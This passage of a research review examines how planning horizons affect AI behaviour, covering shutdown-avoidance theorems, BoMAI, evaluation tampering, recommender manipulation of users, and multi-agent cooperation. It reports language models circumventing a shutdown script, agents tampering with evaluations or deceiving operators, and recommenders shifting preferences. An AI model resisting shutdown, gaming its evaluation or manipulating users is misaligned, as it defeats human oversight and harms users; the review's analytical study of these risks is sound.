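These theorems describe agents that act optimally, which real systems rarely do. The theorems also give every reassignment of rewards equal weight, whereas designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power.

Turner's thesis addresses the first point by extending the results to a wide range of decision-making procedures that need not be optimal. Changing the parameters of these procedures can redirect them towards different outcomes. The more power is at stake, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking. But the result still only describes shares of possible settings, and training doesn't pick a setting at random.

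Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) try to bring training into the argument. Thorstad (2026) sets out their reasoning in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent visits only some states during training. It learns a reward function that leads to the right behaviour in those states, but nothing determines the rewards it assigns elsewhere, so Krakovna and Kramar assume that all reward functions consistent with training are equally likely. The agent then enters a new situation in which it can shut down or go on to other unfamiliar states. Their theorem is that, for a sufficiently high discount factor γ, any learned reward function that favours shutdown will make shutdown the worse choice if the reward of the shutdown state is swapped with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning. If there are several such states, each function that favours shutdown has several equally likely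 counterparts that favour avoiding it.

After the swap, avoiding shutdown is better only if γ is high. Suppose the shutdown state gives a reward of 0.8 per step, and another state, where the agent could stay forever, gives 0.5 per step but takes ten more unrewarded steps to reach. Swapping the rewards gives shutdown 0.5 and the distant state 0.8. The agent then does better by avoiding shutdown only if 0.8γ¹⁰ > 0.5, which requires γ to be above about 0.954.

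Thorstad disputes the assumption that all consistent reward functions are equally likely. He argues that modern systems learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if its training included no albino snakes. Similarly, a model may work out that it should honour an unfamiliar shutdown request. He grants that current training may include too few shutdown requests, but the theorem doesn't show that.

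A companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), argues that counting reward functions is a poor guide to behaviour. Its counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. For example, in the limit as γ approaches 1, an agent with uniform random rewards would enter Dreamland 75% of the time if it had to choose between nine states there and three outside. Either designers can solve the problem by adding a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same and value them alike. In the second case, the number of states doesn't matter, which also undermines the original argument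 about shutdown.

Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. For example, an agent might keep its options open so that it can save whales.

His objections weaken any estimate of how many far-sighted agents would resist shutdown. They weaken the claim about short-sighted agents less, because that claim does not depend on such an estimate. An agent that maximises only its immediate reward will not accept a lower reward now to gain control later, whatever its reward function.

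Some trained systems resist shutdown, though we can learn little about planning horizons from the evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Thorstad reviews, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script and kept solving problems 88% to 95% of the time. When they were prompted to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Stronger wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind found that explaining that models could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem eliminated the resistance in the three leading models it tested.

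Schlatter and colleagues' experiment shows that trained systems can resist shutdown, but not that far-sightedness makes them do it. The models had instructions to finish a task that the shutdown would interrupt, so they could have resisted without valuing anything beyond that task. The experiment also compared models and prompts, not training horizons.

### Patience and the shutdown button

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems showing that agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

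The first theorem, as Thorstad explains it, concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to press it itself. Suppose the agent cares about what happens after the choice but not about whether it interfered with the button. Under some standard assumptions about rational preference, it will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and try to cause the button to be pressed if it prefers to shut down. Only an agent with no preference either way reliably leaves the button alone.

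Thornley concludes that "patience trades off against shutdownability", because a more patient agent will sacrifice more to manipulate the shutdown button. For example, if an agent earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing after shutdown, and someone will press the button in ten steps, disabling the button now saves the agent every reward from that step on. With a discount factor of γ, those rewards are worth γ¹⁰/(1−γ).

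| γ | Most the agent would pay now to disable the button |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 990 |

A designer could therefore deter the agent with γ = 0.9 with a 4-point penalty for interference, but the same penalty would have little effect on the agent with γ = 0.99. Making the agent less patient would make the penalty more effective, but an agent that won't accept small losses now for larger benefits later can't carry out most projects that take time, so it fails the requirement of competence.

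Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out what an agent can learn from a request. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would have bad consequences. An agent that cares about those consequences may then prefer to shut down, just as his dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Patience can help such an agent, because a disaster 100 steps away still matters to it at γ = 0.99 but hardly at all at γ = 0.9. The argument for impatience is therefore strongest for agents that don't care about the harm they cause or don't believe the warning.

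Another approach is to keep the agent patient but make it neutral about how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), building on Thornley's work, train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. In their experiments, as Thorstad describes them, agents collect coins in small grid worlds and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The rewards encourage an agent to reach each possible length equally often and to collect as many coins as it can within that length. The trained agents come close to the best possible score on both measures.

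This separates caring about later rewards within a run from wanting the run to continue, which γ links. But the agent also ignores good reasons to keep going. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more and brings another coin within reach. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tends to press the button and collect both coins. A neutral agent randomises between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. Adding coins that are reachable only in the long game can therefore make the loss in performance arbitrarily large.

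### The boxed myopic agent

Cohen and colleagues designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent whose optimisation horizon ends with the current episode. It maximises its reward within that episode and gives no weight to later ones. It can plan over every step of an episode, so it is not myopic in the strict sense of γ = 0. The design ensures that each episode ends before the agent's actions can affect the outside world.

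BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps count as zero reward. BoMAI could persuade the operator to do something outside, but by the time the operator leaves, all the rewards it maximizes are fixed. Gaining power in the outside world therefore can't increase them, however intelligent BoMAI is.

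This reasoning works only if BoMAI has the right beliefs about its reward. BoMAI learns a model of the world from experience, and two models can fit that experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters. In the other, it is whatever number the computer's memory ends up storing. An agent that believed the second model might try to trick the operator into setting off a process that later changes the memory.

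Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models that use a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that a sufficiently accurate model in which the agent's rewards depend on its effects outside the room needs more memory than the true model, because it has to model the outside world as well as the room. Given this assumption, they prove that as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. The theorem gives no guarantee about the episodes before that point. Their evidence for the memory assumption is modest. Among well-performing agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment.

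A human mentor takes over from BoMAI for some episodes so that it can learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, while needing the mentor less and less. But nobody could run the algorithm, because it has to simulate the entire world under a vast number of models. It is useful as a proof that an agent can be both highly intelligent and indifferent to outside power under stated assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues' MONA applies a related idea to practical training, with an optimisation horizon of one step.

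The restriction also limits what BoMAI can learn to do well. The operator has to reward a cancer treatment proposal before anyone has tried the treatment, so BoMAI learns to make proposals that convince the operator. These will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct proposal. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive the operator, but they think people can fix this by trial and error, for example by asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. This approach relies on the room to contain the harm. If people carry out a flawed proposal in the outside world, the damage can be serious even though the agent gained nothing by it.

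### A ban on long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 *Science* article by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, proposes that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. It favors a ban over required safety tests because such an agent could behave well during a test to gain an opportunity later. A myopic agent would have no reason to behave well now for the sake of a later opportunity.

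A ban on building these agents has to take effect before anyone can observe what they do. Regulators would need to estimate which combinations of computing power, data and training methods could produce a dangerous agent, and developers would have to report what they use. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as long-term planning. A limit on the discount factor or the episode length would be easy to check, but it wouldn't cover a model whose goals extend further into the future than its training horizon.

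## The case that horizon length has no fixed effect

The third position on planning horizons starts from the fact that a patient agent is more willing to give up something now for a larger benefit later, whether that means conserving a lake or disabling its shutdown button. A longer horizon therefore improves behaviour only where good behaviour brings the greater long-term benefit.

### One rule for trust and attack

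Suppose an agent can pay c now to gain g in every later step. The gains are worth γg + γ²g + γ³g + …, which adds up to γg/(1−γ), so paying is worthwhile if

γg/(1−γ) ≥ c.

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ and solving for γ gives

γ ≥ c/(c+g).

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma with a grim-trigger partner, an agent that cooperates loses 2 points now (3 instead of 5) and gains 2 in every later round (3 instead of 1), so the threshold is 1/2, as before. Suppose the agent can also tamper with its own evaluation. To use made-up numbers, if tampering loses it 2 points now and gains it 1 in every later step, the threshold for tampering is 2/3. If tampering loses it 1 and gains it 4, the threshold is 1/5.

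Other acts bring a gain now and a loss later, which reverses the inequality. An act that gains b now and loses d in every later step is worthwhile only if γ ≤ b/(b+d), so it stops being worthwhile once the horizon is long enough.

| Act | Effect now | Effect in each later step | Worthwhile when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with a grim-trigger partner | −2 | +2 | γ ≥ 1/2 |
| Tampering with a well-guarded evaluation | −2 | +1 | γ ≥ 2/3 |
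| Tampering with a poorly guarded evaluation | −1 | +4 | γ ≥ 1/5 |
| Luring users with misleading headlines | +3 | −1 | γ ≤ 3/4 |

As the horizon lengthens, the behaviour with the lower threshold appears first. If the evaluation is well guarded, an agent with γ = 0.6 cooperates and does not tamper with the evaluation. If it is poorly guarded, an agent with γ = 0.4 tampers and still defects against its partner. At γ = 0.9, the agent cooperates and tampers in both cases. Two experimenters studying the poorly guarded setting could therefore reach opposite conclusions. One comparing γ = 0.1 with γ = 0.3 would find that patience causes tampering, while one comparing 0.4 with 0.6 would find that it causes cooperation.

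Sometimes the agent must choose between cooperating and attacking, because attacking a partner ends the partnership. Suppose defecting against the grim-trigger partner yields 5 points now and 1 in every later round, and attacking yields 8 fewer points now but 4 more in each later round. An agent that already cooperates would give up 6 points now to gain 2 in each later round, so it switches to attacking at γ = 6/(6+2) = 3/4. It defects below 1/2, cooperates between 1/2 and 3/4, and attacks above 3/4. Cooperation at γ = 0.7 would then be poor evidence of how the same agent behaves at γ = 0.8.

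Designers can move these thresholds without changing γ. If they have a 70% chance at each step of discovering the tampering and ending its gains, the agent discounts those gains by 0.3γ per step instead of γ. Tampering with the poorly guarded evaluation is then worthwhile only if 0.3γ ≥ 1/5, or γ ≥ 2/3, which is above the threshold for cooperation. If the chance of discovery is more than 80%, tampering isn't worthwhile at any discount factor.

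### When the user's preferences can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops this position for systems that can change what their users want. The usual model of a decision problem has one fixed reward function. The paper's model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds a set of cognitive states, written θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how a person evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change which state the person is in.

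The designer then has to choose which version of the person evaluates each step. One choice is to use the person's cognitive state at the time, which gives the total

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … over H steps,

where s is the state of the outside world, a is the system's action and H is the optimisation horizon. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning optimise something close to it, because each click comes from users as they are at that moment.

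The paper counts a policy as influencing a person if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would under a policy that always does nothing. There is an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person, and none if even one does not. The definition is deliberately broad and covers side effects as well as influence that raises the reward directly.

It also covers influence that many people would welcome. In one example, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once the nudges have energised her, she wants them. This example uses the same numbers as another in which a recommender turns a user into a conspiracy theorist. An influence incentive therefore doesn't prove harm, and nothing in the formal model alone distinguishes the two cases.

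### Three effects of a longer horizon

Earlier work disagreed about how the horizon affects influence. Krueger and colleagues (2020) and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) favoured keeping systems myopic. Everitt and colleagues (2021) and Farquhar and colleagues (2022) gave examples of influence incentives at a horizon of one step. In a 2019 talk, the Google researcher Minmin Chen suggested that a longer horizon can remove some of these incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

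A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes N steps, an agent whose optimisation horizon is shorter than N can't do it during training. Lengthening the horizon doesn't remove any of the options the agent had within a shorter one.

A longer horizon can also make influence worth the reward lost at first. In the conspiracy example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob initially values doing nothing at 10 and the conspiracy content at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values the content at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the recommender stops showing it, he returns to his original state. His total real-time reward is as follows.

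| Optimisation horizon | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy content throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

The recommender can convert Bob in a single step, but its total reward is higher than if it had not converted him only from the third step on. Converting him lowers its reward by 110 in the first step (−100 instead of 10) and raises it by 90 in every later step (100 instead of 10). Over an unlimited future with discounting, converting him therefore gives more total reward when the discount factor γ is above 110/200, or 0.55.

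A myopic recommender would leave the original Bob alone. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him the content, because that earns 100 now and stopping earns −100. This would prevent the recovery he would make if the recommender did nothing. So even in the example that best supports short horizons, a one-step horizon protects only users who are not yet conspiracy theorists.

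A longer horizon can discourage an agent from influencing people in ways that reduce its later reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which attracts a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A recommender with a planning depth of one step shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it. With a depth of two or more steps, it shows ordinary news because it accounts for the later loss.

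This result depends on which horizon changes. If the system instead optimises over an episode of fixed length, it shows news until the last step and then shows clickbait, because the loss of trust would come after the episode ends. Similarly, a player who defects in the known last round of a repeated game faces no retaliation, because there are no rounds left.

### When a long horizon guarantees influence

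Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a condition under which a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. It applies to a finite model with no randomness and two reward functions. The person starts with one reward function and switches permanently to the other only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach. If the system can earn a higher average real-time reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then for a sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy changes the person.

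The proof works because the change causes a loss only once but a gain at every later step. A constant gain per step eventually makes up for any initial loss, though the required horizon can be very long. If influence loses 1,000 points at the start and then gains 1 per step, the gains take more than 1,000 steps to exceed the loss. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's example, because he recovers when the recommender stops, but the same reasoning applies.

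The theorem requires that the advantage last. In another of the paper's examples, a system's first choice commits it for the whole episode to either leaving a person alone or trying to influence them. Leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Trying to influence them loses 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 on the third and 1 less on each step after that.

| Optimisation horizon | Leave the person alone | Influence the person |
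|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 2 | −20 |
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Someone who lengthened the horizon from 4 steps to 8 would conclude that long horizons are dangerous, and someone who lengthened it from 12 to 20 would conclude the opposite. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is an odd number of steps, though they consider such repeated reversals very unlikely in practice. They expect many kinds of influence to go from impossible to possible but not worthwhile, and then to worthwhile, as the horizon grows. If they are right, longer horizons will more often add incentives for influence than remove them.

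### Whose evaluation counts

The effect of the horizon H in Bob's example also depends on the choice of real-time reward. If Bob instead evaluates everything at the end, in whatever cognitive state he is then in, converting him is optimal even at a horizon of one step, because the converted Bob gives the content 100 and the unconverted Bob gives inaction only 10. If the original Bob evaluates everything, converting him is never optimal, however long the horizon.

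Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles evaluation at the end, since people judge a response after reading it. A model can then gain from flattering or persuading the rater within a single response, even with a short horizon.

One could defend real-time reward by saying that Bob's original objection should count for more the longer he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. A large enough initial penalty would stop the recommender from converting him. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could inflate his own numbers in the same way, and the model has no rule for where this escalation should stop.

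Using the original Bob's evaluation also has problems. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system has an incentive to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either produce undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that doing nothing is often its only acceptable policy.

### Evidence from recommender systems

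YouTube has tried to reduce clickbait by looking further ahead. Its recommendations used to favour videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012, YouTube announced that it would instead favour videos that increased total viewing time, counting both the next view and "successive views thereafter". According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), daily views fell by about 20% in one day. YouTube said viewing time rose immediately.

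This fits the clickbait example, but YouTube changed two things at once. It looked beyond the next view, and it counted minutes instead of clicks. Counting minutes would penalise a video that people click on and then abandon, even if YouTube considered only that video. The change therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the longer horizon.

Watch time also had critics inside and outside the company, who said it rewarded outlandish and offensive videos (Fortune, 2019). Carroll and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical tradeoff, in which a longer horizon makes clickbait unprofitable but lets a recommender learn to make users addicted.

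Chen's talk was about a later system called Reinforce, which Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research divisions, developed for YouTube. According to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), it was designed to increase engagement over time by recommending videos that would broaden users' tastes. Chen said that it had raised views across the site by nearly 1%, that it could "lead the users toward a different state", and that it was YouTube's most successful launch in two years. A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but disputed that the launch was the most successful, and said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias towards popular videos.

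Carroll and colleagues cite the talk as a successful test of the idea that a longer horizon reduces clickbait. The New York Times reports a different motive, that users were getting bored with recommendations too similar to what they had already watched. The technical paper, *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018), lists four contributions, on scale, biased training data, recommending several videos at once and exploration. None of them is a comparison of horizons. A rise in views is also weak evidence about influence, because it doesn't show whether users' preferences changed or whether users would have endorsed the change.

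Engagement data alone can't settle this. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that the usual metrics assign no value to changes in preferences, so a system that completely overwrote its users' preferences would score well as long as they stayed engaged. The paper proposes predicting how preferences would have developed without the recommender and measuring how far preferences under the recommender depart from that prediction.

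The evidence doesn't establish that recommenders pursuing long-term engagement will inevitably exploit preference changes. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) claims that policies which do so are "bound to arise", but Carroll and colleagues regard it as an open question whether recommenders in use discover harmful long-term strategies. YouTube officials told The New York Times that internal tests showed recommendations moving viewers of extreme videos towards more moderate ones, but declined to share the data.

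A recommender's true horizon can also be hard to establish. Suppose a system chooses one video at a time, picking the one it predicts will lead to the most viewing time over the rest of the session. It appears myopic, but that prediction depends on what the system will recommend next. Its engineers retrain it on data from its latest version, so it learns which videos lead to more viewing given its own later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. They conclude that such a system's effective optimisation horizon is the longest horizon in the metrics it optimises. In practice, prediction errors, changing users and filters on the recommendations may weaken this effect.

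Designers can also take later harms into account without optimising over a long horizon. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that does this by approximating how its recommendations change users' behaviour across sessions. On four recommendation tasks, it could outperform methods that optimised immediate proxies such as clicks. If designers can identify a harm directly, they may not need to change the horizon. In 2019, YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce the spread of "borderline" content. It says that the time US users spent watching such content through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70% that year.

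### What "it depends" predicts

A theory that allows longer horizons to help, harm or do both in turn could explain any result after the fact. It makes testable predictions only if someone specifies the payoffs in advance. In the tampering example, with c = 1 and g = 4, an optimal agent starts tampering at γ = 1/5. Raising the chance of discovery to 70% should move that threshold to 2/3 and leave the threshold for cooperation at 1/2. An agent with γ = 0.6 should therefore stop tampering and keep cooperating. If it kept tampering or stopped cooperating, the explanation would be wrong for that agent.

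Some predictions require less information. A myopic agent won't give up immediate reward to build trust or prepare an attack, whatever c and g are. If an act helps now and does constant damage later, raising γ can remove the agent's reason to do it but can't restore it.

For systems in use, nobody knows the payoffs this precisely. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function the person could have and how each action would change it. They use their examples to show that certain failures can occur, and don't estimate how often they do. The thresholds also describe optimal agents. A real learner may never discover a worthwhile attack if the first several steps only lose reward, so training may not lead to tampering even when γ is above the threshold.

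A designer who can't estimate the payoffs still has some reason to prefer a shorter horizon, provided that the system can do its job. Lengthening the horizon can only add to the kinds of influence a system is able to learn, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that long-horizon manipulation is likely to be harder to detect and measure. Clickbait, by contrast, does its damage soon enough for a company to notice and penalise it.

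## Whether patient learners cooperate or attack

When the discount factor γ is high enough, cooperation is worthwhile for an agent that already knows how its partner will respond. An agent that learns by trial and error starts without that knowledge, and its partner is usually learning too. In an influential 2017 experiment with such learning agents, more patient agents attacked each other more, but in several later simulations they cooperated more.

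### Apples and wolves

Leibo and colleagues ran the 2017 experiment in two small grid worlds. In the first, Gathering, two players collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a set number of steps. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Firing gives no reward, so a player's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. The researchers measured defection by how often a player fired while both players were in the game.

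In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. The wolves can cooperate by hunting side by side, or by having one find the prey and wait for the other. A wolf defects by catching the prey alone.

Each player was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each of eight possible actions. The two networks learned independently, each treating the other player as part of the environment without modeling how that player learned. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the discount factor γ was 0.99 by default. When Leibo and colleagues varied γ, agents with a higher γ defected more readily in both games.

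Their explanation for Gathering is that removing a rival brings a benefit only later. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a player collects 0.2 apples per step while its rival is around and 0.4 while the rival is gone. Attacking takes 5 steps, during which the player collects nothing, and then removes the rival for 25 steps. At a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the apples lost while attacking have a discounted value of 0.67 and the extra apples gained afterward 0.33, so the player leaves its rival alone. At γ = 0.99, the values are 0.98 and 4.23, so it attacks. Attacking becomes the better choice when γ is above about 0.87.

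The calculation also fits two other findings by Leibo and colleagues. They found less aggression when removal was brief. If the rival stayed away for only 5 steps, the extra apples would never make up for the lost ones. Even agents with high discount factors did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant. The apples then grow back faster than one player can collect them, so a player gains nothing by being alone.

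The Wolfpack result is harder to explain. A wolf that waits for its partner gives up a capture now for a larger reward a little later, so patience should favour waiting. But more patient agents waited less, and Leibo and colleagues don't explain why. γ may have affected what the wolves managed to learn as well as what they valued. Hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, and changing γ can make learning more or less stable. The experiment did not test this explanation, but two other settings unrelated to patience also changed how much the agents defected.

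| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger neural network | More defection | Less defection |

Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of network size by how hard each behaviour is. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so a larger network helps a player attack. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is the harder task, so a larger network helps the wolves cooperate.

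The agents also had no way to enforce a bargain. Each chose its actions from what it could currently see, an area extending 15 squares ahead and 10 from side to side. It could shoot back at a rival in view, but it lacked the record of who had fired earlier that tit-for-tat and grim trigger both require. A patient player in Gathering could therefore gain later from attacking, with little risk of later punishment.

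### How the starting point matters

*Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) removes chance from the learning process by assuming that agents interact infinitely often between changes in behaviour. Each change then reflects exact averages instead of a random sample, so one can follow the agents from any starting behaviour to wherever they end up. The paper applies this method to three standard algorithms: Q-learning, SARSA and actor-critic learning.

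The main example of a social interaction has two environmental states, with a Prisoner's Dilemma in each. The agents see which state they are in but don't remember past moves.

| Moves | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| One defects | 10 for the defector, 0 for the other | 10 for the defector, 0 for the other |

The state changes with a probability of 10% if the agents make the same move and 90% if they make opposite moves. The agents do best by taking turns exploiting each other, one in state 1 and the other in state 2. This gives each of them an average reward of 5 per step, more than they get by always cooperating. Barfuss and colleagues therefore describe the game as more of a coordination problem than a cooperation problem.

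For this game, we can work out when taking turns is an equilibrium. Let D be how much better it is for an agent to be in the state where it exploits its partner than in the state where its partner exploits it. If both keep to their roles, D = 10 − 0.8γD, so D = 10/(1 + 0.8γ). An exploited agent that cooperates raises the chance of moving to its better state from 10% to 90%, which is worth 0.8γD. In state 1, it gives up 2 points to do so. Cooperating is thus at least as good if

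8γ/(1 + 0.8γ) ≥ 2,

or γ ≥ 0.3125. In state 2 it gives up only 1 point, so the threshold there is lower. But a similar calculation shows that defecting in both states is also an equilibrium for any γ up to 0.625. Between 0.3125 and 0.625, the payoffs alone don't determine whether the agents will take turns or defect.

In Barfuss and colleagues' simulations with a discount factor of γ = 0.45, the outcome depended on how the learners behaved at the start. With the same game and algorithm, two actor-critic learners ended up taking turns perfectly from one starting behaviour and defecting in both states from another.

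They then varied γ from two almost identical starting points. In the first, both agents cooperated with 50% probability in each state. In the second, one agent cooperated with 51% probability in state 1 and 49% in state 2, and the other did the reverse. From the uneven start, all three algorithms found the turn-taking solution once γ passed a critical value. From the even start, there was no critical value, and none of the algorithms came close to taking turns. Their cooperation rose only when γ was near 1, and then only gradually.

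The agents fail from the even start partly because the idealised model leaves out chance. They begin alike, have the same settings and play a symmetric game, so without chance they change in the same way and can't settle into opposite roles. Real learners have different luck, which would usually break the tie. The result still shows that a threshold in γ can depend on a difference in initial behaviour as small as one point.

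Even from the uneven start, a higher γ didn't always increase cooperation. Once γ had passed the critical value, raising it further towards 1 made Q-learners and SARSA learners somewhat less likely to play the cooperative move.

Barfuss and colleagues also tested a second two-state game that is a true cooperation problem. When the agents repeatedly play only one state's game, they learn to defect at every discount factor γ, whichever state it is. When their moves can change the state, agents that start out cooperating 50% of the time learn to cooperate if γ is large enough. As in the climate games, the environment sustains cooperation in place of retaliation.

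### Reputation among neighbours

*Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, each playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. An agent scores 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + b for exploiting a cooperator and −b for being exploited. Each agent sees how many of the five agents in its neighbourhood, including itself, are cooperating. It also has a reputation between 0 and 1, which rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects.

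With b at 0.42, Zhao and colleagues found cooperation only when the discount factor γ was high and the learning rate was low. The learning rate sets how far each new experience changes an agent's estimates. At γ = 0.9, raising the learning rate alone moved the population from widespread cooperation to universal defection. They conclude that a high γ helps agents recognise the delayed collective benefits of cooperating, while a high learning rate overwrites what agents learned in earlier rounds.

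These agents are not purely selfish, however. Each one learns from the reward

(1 − r) × its own payoff + r × its neighbours' average payoff,

where r is the neighbours' average reputation. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that reputation leaves the game's payoffs unchanged, but it does change the reward. By cooperating instead of defecting, an agent loses 0.42 of its own payoff and raises its neighbours' average payoff by 1.42/4, or 0.355. If r = 0.5, the weighted loss is 0.21 and the weighted gain 0.18, so defecting brings more immediate reward. If r = 0.8, the loss is 0.08 and the gain 0.28, so cooperating does.

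Even a myopic agent has a reason to cooperate once reputation r exceeds 4b/(1 + 5b), which is 0.54 here. Reputations start at an average of 0.5, just below this threshold, so the population needs a way to get past it. Patience helped in the simulations, but the patient agents were anticipating their neighbours' gains as well as their own, so the study is weak evidence about patient agents that care only about themselves.

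Chance also mattered near the point where cooperation breaks down. With b = 0.47 and γ = 0.9, some populations ended with about 80% cooperation and others with none, depending on their random starting conditions. In the successful runs, a cluster of cooperators survived the early spread of defection, grew and merged with others. The learned estimates from a similar case, with b = 0.45, show why the other runs failed. Agents rarely had several cooperating neighbours, so their estimates for such neighbourhoods stayed close to their random starting values. Equally patient agents cooperated in other runs, but these agents had too little experience of cooperative neighbourhoods to learn the value of cooperating there.

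### Looking further ahead with a model of the partner

Two other studies from 2026 vary planning depth instead of γ. Their agents run simulations before they act, unlike the agents in the experiments described so far. Both studies use active inference, an approach from neuroscience in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of the world and picks actions that it expects to lead to preferred outcomes and, in some versions, useful information.

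*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Its agent predicts its partner's moves from past play and values outcomes by a weighted average of both players' payoffs. The weight on the partner's payoff, λ, runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that cares only about its partner. At depth H, the agent compares all 2ᴴ sequences of its own next H moves, chooses its first move accordingly, and plans again in the next round.

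With λ = 0.3 and tit-for-tat as the partner, increasing the agent's planning depth from one step to two raised its cooperation rate from 47% to 95%. A simplified case shows why one extra step can matter so much. Suppose a selfish agent expects tit-for-tat to cooperate this round and copy the agent's move in the next.

| Plan | This round | Next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 | 5 | 8 |
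| Cooperate, then cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defect, then defect | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Defect, then cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |

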